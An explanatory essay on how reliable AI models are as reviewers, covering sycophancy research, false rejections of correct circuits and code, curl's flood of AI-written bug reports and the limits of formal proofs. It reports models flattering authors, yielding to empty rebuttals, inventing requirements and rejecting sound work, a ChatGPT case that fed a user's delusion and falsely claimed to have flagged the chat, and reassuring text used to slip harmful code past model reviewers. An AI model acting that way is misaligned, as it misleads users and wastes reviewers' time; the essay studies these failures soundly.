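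Dekoninck and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 56 false statements with two different requests. When asked to prove them, the model scored 13.8%, so at most about one response in seven rejected the statement or admitted to having no proof. When asked whether each statement was true or false, it correctly called 60.7% of them false. Random guessing would get 50%, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. But the model called only 18.7% of the corresponding true statements false, which shows that it could partly tell the two kinds apart. It made little use of that ability when the request assumed that a proof existed.

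Asking a model whether the lock service is sound leaves it free to say no, but engineers often make requests that assume the design is sound, such as for a deployment plan, a summary for management or an argument that the service never loses a change. The result can look like an endorsement even though nobody asked for a review. None of these studies measured how often models point out a design fault in response to such requests, but the mathematical tests suggest that false reassurance is more likely than when the user asks directly whether the design is sound.

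The risk may also grow when the model helped to create the design. Petrov and colleagues edited conversations so that a false theorem appeared to be the model's own suggestion, then asked for a proof. GPT-5 was largely unaffected, but the weaker models accepted false theorems more often, by up to 15.6 points. Asking for the review in a new conversation would remove that history, but it would also remove the record of the team's decisions, which Farrag found that reviewers need to notice what the document leaves out.

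## What happens when the author argues back?

Authors often dispute a reviewer's findings. If a model reports that a paused client could overwrite newer data in the lock service, the author may explain that the storage already prevents this, or may insist that the model is wrong without giving a reason. The model then has to keep or withdraw the finding, and either choice can be wrong.

### Rebuttals without evidence

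Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI reviews science*, using 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. A quarter had been rejected, and the rest were split equally among the conference's three grades of acceptance. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 reviewed each paper and scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers then answered the criticisms with an automatically generated rebuttal that was confident but contained no new evidence, and the models scored each paper again.

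The scores rose by an average of 0.53 points (0.42 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.65 for GPT-5.1). According to the paper's text, 81% of the papers scored higher (89% according to a figure caption) and none scored lower. Rejected papers gained about as much as the best ones.

The same models also responded to cues that had nothing to do with a paper's content. Adding a sentence that attributed the work to a world-leading laboratory raised scores by 0.25 points, while naming a lesser-known institution lowered them by 0.72. Rewriting the main claims in cautious language lowered scores by 0.39 points on average. Assertive wording also lowered Gemini's scores by 0.10 and GPT-5.1's by 0.24, close to the 0.26 that GPT-5.1 deducted for cautious wording.

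Human reviewers seem harder to persuade. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports that the overall score changed after the authors' rebuttal in 29.7% of the reviews it examined, usually by half a point. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that rebuttals were more likely to raise scores if they supported clarifications with evidence and avoided vague defences. The two models changed their scores far more often, and in response to the kind of rebuttal that persuades people least. But a human score can also stay the same because the reviewer never read the reply.

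Wang and colleagues describe no test in which the models scored a paper a second time without a rebuttal, so part of the rise in scores may come from asking twice. They also describe no test in which the rebuttal contained good evidence, so the result can't show whether the models distinguish a good answer from an empty one.

### When should a reviewer change its mind?

A reviewer that never withdrew a finding would be useless in a conversation, because authors often know things that the document leaves out. Bayes' rule gives the size of a justified change:

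new odds of a fault = old odds × (chance of this reply if the fault is real ÷ chance of this reply if it is not).

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) that the lock service has the paused-client fault. The table uses invented figures to show how three replies should change that estimate.

| Author's reply | Chance of this reply if the fault is real | Chance of this reply if there is no fault | New probability of a fault |
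|---|---|---|---|
| Insists that the reviewer has misunderstood | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| States that the storage rejects late writes | 10% | 30% | 57% |
| States this and supplies the storage's documentation | 1% | 30% | 12% |

An author's insistence alone should not change the reviewer's confidence, because authors insist just as often when their designs are broken. A specific claim about the storage deserves some weight even without proof, since an author is more likely to make it when it is true. A reviewer who responds to such a claim by lowering their confidence in the flaw from 80% to 57% has acted sensibly, even if the author later turns out to have misremembered.

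A change of verdict does not by itself prove sycophancy, and neither does a small rise in nearly every score. If confident authors are right slightly more often than hesitant ones, a confident reply should raise every score a little. To tell whether a change is justified, researchers need something to compare it with.

### Separating persuasion from deference

A useful way to measure sycophancy is to compare how a model responds to the user's opinion and to someone else's. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models how likely an outcome was when the prompt contained no opinion, when it gave a named third person's belief that the outcome would happen, and when it gave the same belief as the user's own. The tasks included predicting how a conversation would end and judging whether an action was moral. If a model's estimate shifts as much for the third person as for the user,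 the model is treating the opinion as evidence, rightly or wrongly. Only the additional shift for the user counts as sycophancy.

They measured each shift in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the model's stated probability. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.398 when the opinion was the user's and by 0.323 when it was a third person's. From a starting estimate of 50%, these shifts would take it to 60% and 58%. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, hardly shifted for the third person but would have gone from 50% to 76% for the user. Without the third-person comparison, a tester might have attributed all of GPT-4o mini's shift to sycophancy, when about four fifths of it had nothing to do with the user.

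The comparison works less well for design review, because the author of a design usually knows more about it than a stranger does. It can therefore be reasonable to give the author's word extra weight.

Atwell and colleagues also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. They asked the model how likely an outcome was before some piece of evidence, and how likely that evidence was if the outcome did or didn't happen. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the model's estimate should be after the evidence. When the model's actual estimate was already too high, adding the user's opinion generally made the error larger. When it was too low, the opinion usually made the error smaller, but only because one mistake partly cancelled another. The calculation doesn't treat the opinion as evidence, so it would also count a justified response to it as an error.

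Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, looked instead at how certain the model was before anyone disagreed with it. They asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and recorded how much the answers varied. They then had each model answer a shorter version of each question and suggested a different option, which was always wrong. They called it pure sycophancy when a model that had always given the same answer still switched.

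GPT-5.4 changed its answer on 5.5% of the economics questions it had always answered the same way, and on 21.9% of those where its answers had varied. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7.0% and 77.2%. Uncertainty mattered much less in medical diagnosis, where GPT-5.4 changed its answer on 16.6% of the questions it had answered consistently and 18.1% of the others. Models also changed their answers more readily when the suggestion was plausible, and generally when the prompt attributed it to an expert, such as the attending physician.

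These figures show that some apparent sycophancy comes from uncertainty, and it may be sensible for an uncertain model to listen to the user. But a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, so consistency doesn't prove that it knows the answer. Because every suggestion was wrong, the experiment can't show whether models yield more readily to good suggestions than to bad ones.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) also asked the model to answer again when the user had not objected, which Wang and colleagues did not do. Huang and Zhang replayed the same conversations with and without the objection, about 760,000 times in all, so any difference in how often the model changed its answer must come from the objection.

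On 240 moral questions, a model's response to a contrary opinion barely predicted its response to a plain challenge. Stating the opposite view fairly confidently made GPT-5 mini change its answer 38.1 percentage points more often, while a mild challenge that stated no view added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposite view added 13.1 points and the mild challenge added 21.7. Neither had any effect on Claude Opus 5. A single sycophancy score could therefore be a poor guide to how a model will respond to a particular author.

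Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems to check whether the changes were improvements. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite answer and by 65 when the user only challenged its answer. It usually reworked the problem. Only 15% of its replies showed new calculations without an objection, but 70% to 91% did under four of the six polite objections, and most of those reached the correct answer. When the user stated the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 instead abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. It switched in 98% of its replies that showed no new work.

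If a model withdraws a finding about the lock service, the author can also check whether it traced the paused client's write again or only apologised. But written reasoning doesn't guarantee that the model is right. On a small set of problems, Huang and Zhang planted a faulty calculation in Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer, and the model then defended its wrong result against challenges more firmly than when the earlier answer contained only the result.

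### What agreement does to the author

Most of these experiments measure the model, but the damage depends on how the author responds. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used two GPT-4.1 chatbots, one that supported their mistaken ideas and one that corrected them.

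Students achieved an average of 49.3% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one, and the latter figure is not clearly above zero. They brought misconceptions to both at similar rates, but spent more time following bad advice from the agreeable one. Even so, they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 didn't notice that one was more agreeable. Some noticed a difference but attributed it to their own questions.

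The gap probably overstates the harm from ordinary chatbots. Bo and colleagues told one chatbot to agree, and they gave both an unusual advantage by having another model, with access to the solutions, first identify each student's misconceptions. The study is better evidence that people can fail to notice sycophancy than of how much it harms them in normal use.

Correcting people doesn't always help. One student argued that a program couldn't be overfitting (matching its training data too closely) because it used only six features. The corrective chatbot explained that the program was overfitting, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

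A model can also mislead an author without stating anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, a version of a classic psychology task. GPT-5.1-Chat then gave them two more sets of three numbers, and after each set they stated a rule and their confidence in it. Many people start with a guess like "numbers that go up by two", but the actual rule was that all three numbers must be even.

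| How the chatbot picked its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (on a scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Praise doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because 11.8% of participants found the rule with a chatbot that was told to flatter them but not how to choose examples.

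Batista and Griffiths explain the false confidence without assuming that people are irrational. Suppose one in ten random sets of even numbers goes up by two. If the chatbot picks sets at random, each set that goes up by two multiplies the odds of "up by two" over "any even numbers" by ten, so two such sets multiply them by 100. But if the chatbot chose those sets because the participant had mentioned the rule, they are no evidence for it. Someone who doesn't know how the chatbot chose them can reason soundly and will still become far too confident.

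The same thing could happen to an engineer who asks a model for situations where the lock service protects the file. The model can list dozens of crashes and delays that the service handles correctly without mentioning the one that breaks it. Real designs are more complex than a number puzzle, though, and Batista and Griffiths' participants had little at stake in a task that took about five minutes. Most of them didn't find the rule even with random examples.

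### Discoveries that were not there

These effects can build up in a long conversation. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (Hill and Freedman, 2025), a *New York Times* article, describes the case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto. His conversation with ChatGPT began with a question about pi (Michigan Public, 2026). Over about three weeks in May 2025, he spent nearly 300 hours talking to it and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break encryption and make objects levitate. He contacted cybersecurity agencies, and his health, work and family life suffered.

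Futurism reports that Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times for its honest opinion, including whether he sounded delusional, and that it once replied "Not even remotely crazy". Each answer in a conversation builds on everything before it, so asking 50 times doesn't produce 50 independent opinions. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) includes a comment from Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that they have strayed into absurdity and correcting course.

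Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the transcript. Nolan also reports that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, finally broke free with the help of Google's Gemini. Gemini may have been the better critic, or it may have helped mainly because it hadn't taken part in the earlier conversation, and we can't tell which from a single case.

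Anyone who thinks they have made a discovery with a chatbot can deliberately copy that last step by giving a short account of the idea to a different model, with its memory turned off, without saying whose idea it is. It helps to decide beforehand how much a negative answer will count, because disappointing verdicts are easy to explain away. Taking the criticism back to the original chatbot is risky because the chatbot may talk the author out of accepting it.

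If the idea survives, the next step is to find something it predicts that existing theories don't, write down which result would refute it, and run the experiment. An expert is much more likely to read a one-page summary with the data attached than a long transcript.

These checks have weaknesses. A new model may also flatter the author, and two models can judge the same essay very differently. Requiring an experiment would exclude some good science, such as a simpler explanation of existing data, and might discourage people with sound ideas. But if the requirement is relaxed, people who are already convinced will readily decide that their own work is an exception. Even an idea that passes the checks, and is both new and correct, may interest no one in the field. Asking a model to search for earlier work is a better way to find out whether an idea is new than asking for the model's opinion.

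By late 2026, AI systems had also made real discoveries, including computer-checked proofs that solved famous mathematical problems, so a model's involvement is no longer a good reason to dismiss a claimed breakthrough. How much this should raise confidence in a particular claim depends on what share of such claims are real. Suppose a check passes 90% of real discoveries and 5% of imaginary ones. A claim that passes has less than a 2% chance of being real if one claim in 1,000 is real, and nearly a 50% chance if one in 20 is.

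Nobody knows the true proportion, and it may not have risen for people working alone with a chatbot, since better models can also make false theories more convincing. The clearer change is that a model can now help check an idea by writing a proof for a computer to verify or a program that tests a prediction. The result doesn't depend on the model's assessment of the idea.

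## How often do models object to sound work?

Furtmann and Gerard's reviewers almost never approved a flawed research method, but they often recommended major revision of a sound one. Models also object to sound circuit designs. RTLReviewBench, Mahmud's hardware test from November 2026, can measure how often this happens because it pairs every faulty module with a correct one that has the same specification.

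### Correct circuits that models reject

The modules are in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Of the 114 faulty ones, 97 are failed attempts by code-generating models to meet the specification. Engineers inserted the faults in the other 17 by hand. The reviewers had to judge each module by reading it, without running a simulation.

| Reviewer | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
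|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |

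Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but their false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. A test with only faulty modules would have made these eleven look almost equally good. In total, the twelve models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times, with Llama 3.3 70B responsible for 30 of the misses.

Price is a poor guide to how often a model rejects correct modules. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Mahmud classes as a budget model, rejected two, while the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 13. Haiku does, however, belong to a newer generation. A model's stated confidence doesn't always help either. Gemma 4 reported full confidence in 224 of its 228 verdicts, but 48 of the 228 were wrong.

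### Broken rules and invented requirements

Mahmud read the false rejections and found three recurring causes. In some, the model misapplied a rule of Verilog. One correct module shifts a 4-bit number to the left and stores the result in 8 bits. Gemini 3.8 Flash objected, with 98% confidence, that the highest bits would be lost. But Verilog widens the number to 8 bits before shifting it, so no bits are lost.

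In other cases, the model invented a requirement that wasn't in the specification, such as a particular delay or style of reset. The third cause was that models were too strict about the language. For example, they rejected features that are allowed in SystemVerilog, the newer version of Verilog.

Five of the commercial reviewers made 86 false rejections, 61 of which came from GPT-4.1 mini. Mahmud found that 38 of the 86 concerned matters such as bit widths, truth tables and the encoding of states, 30 concerned timing or resets, and 15 concerned language features or style. In the remaining three, the model's explanation contradicted its verdict.

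Models make similar mistakes when they review software. Jin and Chen examined why models had rejected correct Python programs and found that the models had also added requirements, raised concerns about extreme inputs that the requirements didn't cover, and reported runtime errors that didn't exist. Some models rejected working code because they judged it slow or hard to read.

For a design document, it can be harder to tell whether a reviewer has invented a requirement. Suppose a reviewer rejects the repaired lock service because clients don't get the lock in the order they asked for it. If the specification has no requirement about order, the verdict is wrong. But the author may have forgotten to include one, in which case the objection is useful as a question. A complete specification would settle the matter, but few early designs have one.

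Even Mahmud's specifications caused a problem of this sort. All twelve models rightly rejected one "correct" module. A table in the specification requires an output of 1 for a certain input, but the module gives 0, and the simulation test doesn't check that case. Those 12 objections are among the 325 counted as false, and they include one of the two counted against Haiku.

The rates may be higher on other hardware. Longer designs with several interacting blocks drew the most rejections, and all of Mahmud's modules are short. Also, 97 of the pairs come from a public collection whose correct solutions may have been in the models' training data, which would make those solutions easier to recognise as correct.

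### Real bugs, wrong reasons

A reviewer that objects to most designs will object to most faulty ones, whether or not it has understood them. In one faulty module, the reset acts immediately, although the specification requires it to wait for the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both called the module buggy, but they blamed a legal way of connecting an output and never mentioned the reset. An engineer who followed their advice would have changed working code and left the fault in place.

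The models named the real defect in most of their correct "buggy" verdicts. GPT-4.1 gave a false technical reason for 9 of its 112 correct verdicts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave none in 113. Llama 3.3 70B gave false reasons for 12 of its 84 and vague ones for another 23.

Mahmud had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the reasons. Both judged models from their own company more favorably, Sonnet by up to 9 percentage points. To limit this bias, Mahmud used a third company's model to settle disagreements. A person then checked the 50 explanations labelled false and agreed with 48 of the labels.

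Ten of the twelve models missed real bugs more often than artificial ones in the same designs. Mahmud suggests this is because an artificial bug changes a single visible symbol, while a code-generating model's bug is surrounded by code written to look right. The false rejection rate was about the same in both tests (22% and 21%), as expected, because both used the same correct modules.

### What an objection is worth

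The chance that an objection is right depends on both the reviewer and how common faults are in the work under review. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 without extended thinking each missed 4 of the 114 bugs, but they differ in how often they reject correct modules. GPT-5.4 has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.4 and Haiku about 3.9, so Haiku is better at telling faulty modules from correct ones and isn't just slower to object.

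Suppose a team submits 100 modules, of which 10 are buggy. Each model will flag 96.5% of the buggy ones, or 9.65 on average. GPT-5.4 will also reject 28.9% of the 90 correct modules, or about 26, so 27% of its objections (9.65 of 35.7) will be right. Haiku will reject about 1.6 correct modules, so 86% of its objections will be right.

In general,

precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F),

where b is the share of modules that are buggy, D the detection rate and F the false rejection rate. The table applies this formula, and the matching one for approvals, to four values of b.

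| Buggy modules in 100 | GPT-5.4's objections that are right | Haiku's objections that are right | GPT-5.4's approvals that are wrong | Haiku's approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 36% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 27% | 86% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 77% | 98% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| 80 | 93% | 99.5% | 16.5% | 12.5% |

When 80 modules in 100 are buggy, as they might be in a batch of first drafts, GPT-5.4's objections are nearly always right, but about one in six of the modules it approves is buggy. It still misses only 3.5% of the bugs, but with so many buggy modules and so few correct ones, those misses make up a larger share of its approvals. A team with rough drafts therefore has more reason to doubt approvals than objections, and the reverse is true for well-tested work.

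These figures assume that the rates from Mahmud's test apply to the team's modules, which they may not. The bugs left in well-tested work are probably harder to find than those in a first draft, so the detection rate would fall along with the share of buggy modules. Haiku's false rejection rate is based on only two rejections. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, in which case only 63% of Haiku's objections would be right if 10 modules in 100 were buggy.

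The comparison also disadvantages GPT-5.4, which ran without hidden reasoning and typically wrote about 70 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, compared with nearly 480 for Haiku. The difference could be much smaller if GPT-5.4 were allowed to reason at greater length.

### Same code, different author

A model's false rejection rate can change with the text around the work it reviews. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether code was vulnerable to attack. They used 435 pieces of C and C++ code with known vulnerabilities and a harmless counterpart of each. They kept the code the same and varied what the request said about the code's author, the purpose of the review or the result of an earlier check.

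| Model | What the request said | Vulnerable code flagged | Harmless code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Recognising safe code prevents delays | 69.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Missing vulnerable code can cause a breach | 90.5% | 88.7% |
| Mistral Small 3 | A principal security engineer wrote this | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Mistral Small 3 | A newly hired junior developer wrote this | 87.6% | 88.7% |
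| Llama 3.3 | An automated analysis marked this safe | 28.3% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | An automated analysis marked this vulnerable | 69.2% | 67.6% |

A warning about breaches lowered GPT-5.2's threshold for flagging code but hardly affected its ability to tell vulnerable code from harmless code. The share it flagged rose just as much for harmless code as for vulnerable code. Its d′, a measure of that ability where 0 means none, was 0.06 without the warning and 0.10 with it. A test that used only vulnerable code would wrongly suggest that the warning makes the model a much better reviewer.

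The other models and requests show the same pattern. Across 48 comparisons, each extra percentage point of detection came with 0.994 extra points of false alarms on average. Precision mostly stayed near 50%, which is what random guessing would achieve when half the code is vulnerable.

The explanations also suggest that the models weren't looking more carefully. GPT-5.2 missed nine vulnerable pieces of code when the request named no author or the junior developer, but flagged them when it named the security engineer. It identified the real problem in only two of the nine, was partly right about two more and wrong about five. One piece of code crashes if a file contains duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 flagged it for a different memory error that wasn't there.

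The two rates match almost perfectly partly because the models did so badly on this code. Even with a neutral request, GPT-5.2 flagged about 86% of the harmless code. When a reviewer can barely tell good code from bad, changing its threshold moves both rates about equally. For a more skilled reviewer, the changes would differ, as they did for the invented quick and slow objectors at the start, whose detection rates were 30 points apart and false rejection rates 24. The models in this experiment were also limited to explanations of ten words, which may have limited their reasoning. Nobody has shown that the same remarks would have nearly as large an effect on a reviewer like Haiku when it reviews code it can judge well.

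The direction of the change is hard to predict. All eight models flagged more code when the request stressed the danger of missing a vulnerability or asked for violations of coding guidelines. When the stated author varied, the five open-weight models flagged more of the junior developer's code, while GPT-5.2 flagged slightly more of the expert's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared unaffected by the author's security credentials, but only because its changes cancelled out, with 12 vulnerabilities caught only when the author was the junior developer and 15 only when it was the expert. The author mattered about twice as much for vulnerabilities that take reasoning to find as for those with an obvious pattern. Finding the lock service's paused-client fault also takes reasoning.

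It can be sensible for a reviewer to change its threshold for objecting. It should object more readily if junior developers' code contains more faults or an earlier check has found one, and less readily if false alarms cause expensive delays. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a closer look at harmless code would find nothing, so false alarms shouldn't rise. That is true of looking more closely, but reasonable suspicion also lowers the threshold, which raises the rates of both correct objections and false alarms.

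Some of these results are harder to defend. A reputation for writing fast code has little to do with security, yet it changed the open-weight models' detection rates by 24 points on average, more than a security expert's reputation did (18 points). Prior suspicion also doesn't justify naming a fault that doesn't exist. The effect is a security risk too, because someone could surround harmful code with reassuring text to get it past a model. Telling the models to ignore such text did not reliably prevent this.

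### What objections cost the people who receive them

Someone has to check every objection, and curl's maintainers have described that work. curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, installed in billions of phones, cars and other devices. From 2019, the project paid for reports of security vulnerabilities, and language models made such reports very easy to write.

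Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, described the security reports the project received in the first half of 2025 in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). About 20% were what he calls AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team for between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. At 20 reports for every real vulnerability, the team would have spent between 30 and 240 person-hours for each one it learned about. Not all of that time was due to models, because people were also sending more bad reports of their own.

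The curl project tried to discourage bad reports. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that Stenberg added a form asking whether the sender had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning senders failed because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

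Models were already finding real faults in curl by then. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the team a list of more than 200 possible problems, mostly found with the AI tool ZeroPath. Stenberg writes that few were complete false alarms and that the list led to about 50 fixes. The same kind of technology had also produced the worthless reports, so much depended on the tool and the person using it.

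By April 2026, the worthless reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of reports were now real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI, and that nearly all the senders had used a model. Better models are a likely reason, since maintainers of more than 20 other projects told him they saw the same trend. Ending payments may also have helped by removing the reason to send in guesses.

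The better reports created even more work. By late May, more than one report was arriving each day, about twice the rate of 2025. Maintainers can dismiss a false report, but for a valid one they have to fix the fault, find out when it first appeared and publish a notice. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on reports, and his wife voiced concern about his hours. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July, which Stenberg calls possibly the project's best decision in a long while. In October, they began handling less serious vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help.

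Whether a report is correct depends on what it claims. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes a scan with Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted one. Of the other four, three described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation, and one was a bug but not a vulnerability. The scan also listed about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

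A larger scan in November by Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects, claimed 45 vulnerabilities. As Stenberg reports, the team classed them like this:

- 5 were vulnerabilities
- 36 were ordinary bugs
- 3 were not bugs
- 1 was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner's precision was 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for faults of any kind. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% isn't directly comparable with the spring's 15% to 16%. Many of the bugs were ones no user had ever run into.

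The base-rate calculation partly explains why precision is low for a program like curl. Its developers have tested and corrected its code, about 176,000 lines, for decades, so serious faults are rare and even a good reviewer will raise many minor objections for each serious fault it finds. These figures don't give a false rejection rate, because nobody counted how much sound code the models examined without objecting.

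Ignoring the reports would be dangerous. An Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had earlier found a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was the first vulnerability the curl team had rated high severity since October 2023.

Reports now often include a small program that triggers the fault, so the maintainers can run it instead of relying on the model's argument, though Stenberg still finds the reports far too long. An objection to an unbuilt design rarely comes with anything to run, so the designer has to work through the reasoning by hand.

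## What does formal verification establish that a review cannot?

In formal verification, a computer does some of the reasoning about a design. A reviewer who approves a design has looked for faults and found none, but may have missed one. A proof covers every sequence of events that the mathematical model of the design allows, including those nobody has thought of. However, it establishes only the property that the engineer chose to prove, so the design can still be broken in other ways.

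### From a design to a proof

The engineer starts by writing a specification. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides it into the properties the system must have and the assumptions about its surroundings, such as the network. The storage in the repaired lock service rejects any write numbered lower than one it has accepted, so the engineer might choose the property that the numbers on accepted writes never decrease. One assumption would be that the storage compares the number and saves the new value in a single step.

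The engineer then describes the design as a set of states and the steps between them. Here, a state consists of the value in the file, the highest number accepted so far and what each client has done. A client can take three steps: obtain a number, read the file and write to it. The model lets a lease expire at any moment, so it covers pauses of every length without needing a clock.

One of the two main ways to check the property is to use a model checker, a program that starts from the first state and tries every possible step until it finds no new states. If the property fails anywhere, the program prints the steps that led there. This works only if the model is finite and small enough to search. Two clients with three steps each can take their turns in 20 orders, three clients in 1,680 and ten clients in more than 10²⁴. Model checkers save work by visiting each state only once, but they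 can still run out of time or memory.

A proof can cover any number of clients. The proof for this property shows that it holds at the start, when the storage has accepted nothing, and that every step preserves it, because the storage rejects lower numbers and no other step affects which writes it has accepted. The property therefore holds after any number of steps. Most real proofs are much harder. A failed attempt at a proof also doesn't show that the property is false, whereas a model checker can show this by finding a sequence of steps that violates it.

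*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes Veil, a tool that produces a full proof when a property is true and prints a sequence of steps that violates it when it is false. Veil's developers used it on Rabia, a protocol that lets several machines agree on a value, and found an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier verification.

People and models wrote most of the recent proofs described here in Lean, a language created by de Moura. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. If the kernel works correctly, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker will reject any nonsense a model invents. In Petrov and colleagues' test, models wrote their false proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which a kernel can't check. An author's confidence or reputation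 changed some models' reviews, but it has no effect on a kernel.

### A valid proof and a lost update

Suppose the file holds a counter that stands at 10, and clients A and B each want to add 1.

| What happens | Highest number accepted | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| A obtains number 33, reads 10 and pauses | none | 10 |
| A's lease expires, and B obtains number 34 and reads 10 | none | 10 |
| A resumes and writes 11, which the storage accepts because it has seen no higher number | 33 | 11 |
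| B writes 11 | 34 | 11 |

The counter should be at 12. The proof is still valid, because the storage accepted number 33 and then number 34, so the numbers never fell. The specification was too weak because it didn't cover the value that a client reads before it writes.

If A obtains its number first, the other five steps can happen in ten orders. In three of them, A writes before B reads, and the counter correctly reaches 12. In four, B writes before A, so the storage rejects A's write and A can try again. In the other three, the storage accepts both writes and one increment is lost. The numbers on accepted writes never fall in any of the ten orders, so a model checker would report no problem.

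A better property is that the counter always equals its starting value plus the number of accepted writes. A model checker would find a sequence like the one in the table. One way to repair the design is to have clients send their numbers with reads as well as writes. Once B has read the file with number 34, the storage rejects A's write with number 33, and the new property holds in all ten orders.

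This specification is still incomplete, because storage that rejected every write would satisfy it. The engineer also has to require that some writes eventually succeed. A proof checker can't detect such gaps, since it has no record of what the engineer wanted. A reviewer can find them by asking what the numbers are for.

### Bugs in verified systems

Researchers have made similar mistakes in real systems. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with computer-checked proofs. Two were in the specifications, three in the verification tools and 11 in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

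More than eight months of searching turned up no bugs in the three verified research prototypes' protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate. Comparable unverified systems, even mature ones, have many known protocol bugs. The proofs therefore seem to have removed the kind of fault they addressed, although three prototypes are a small sample.

One of the specification bugs resembles the lost update. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a system could meet this specification and still add 2 to a counter when a client asked it to add 1.

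The shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment the code ran in. Verdi's server was written as if a client's whole request would always arrive at once, and it crashed when only part of one arrived. Chapar was written for a reliable network but sent its updates in a way that could lose or duplicate them, so a duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one.

A case from 2026 shows the same pattern in software that AI wrote and verified. Claude had produced a compression library, lean-zip, with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how kirancodes had another Claude agent attack the library. The agent received the code without its proofs or documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on finding a bug. It ran more than 105 million tests in about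 19 hours and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. It also found that a 156-byte file with a recorded data size of several exabytes could crash lean-zip's archive reader. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader.

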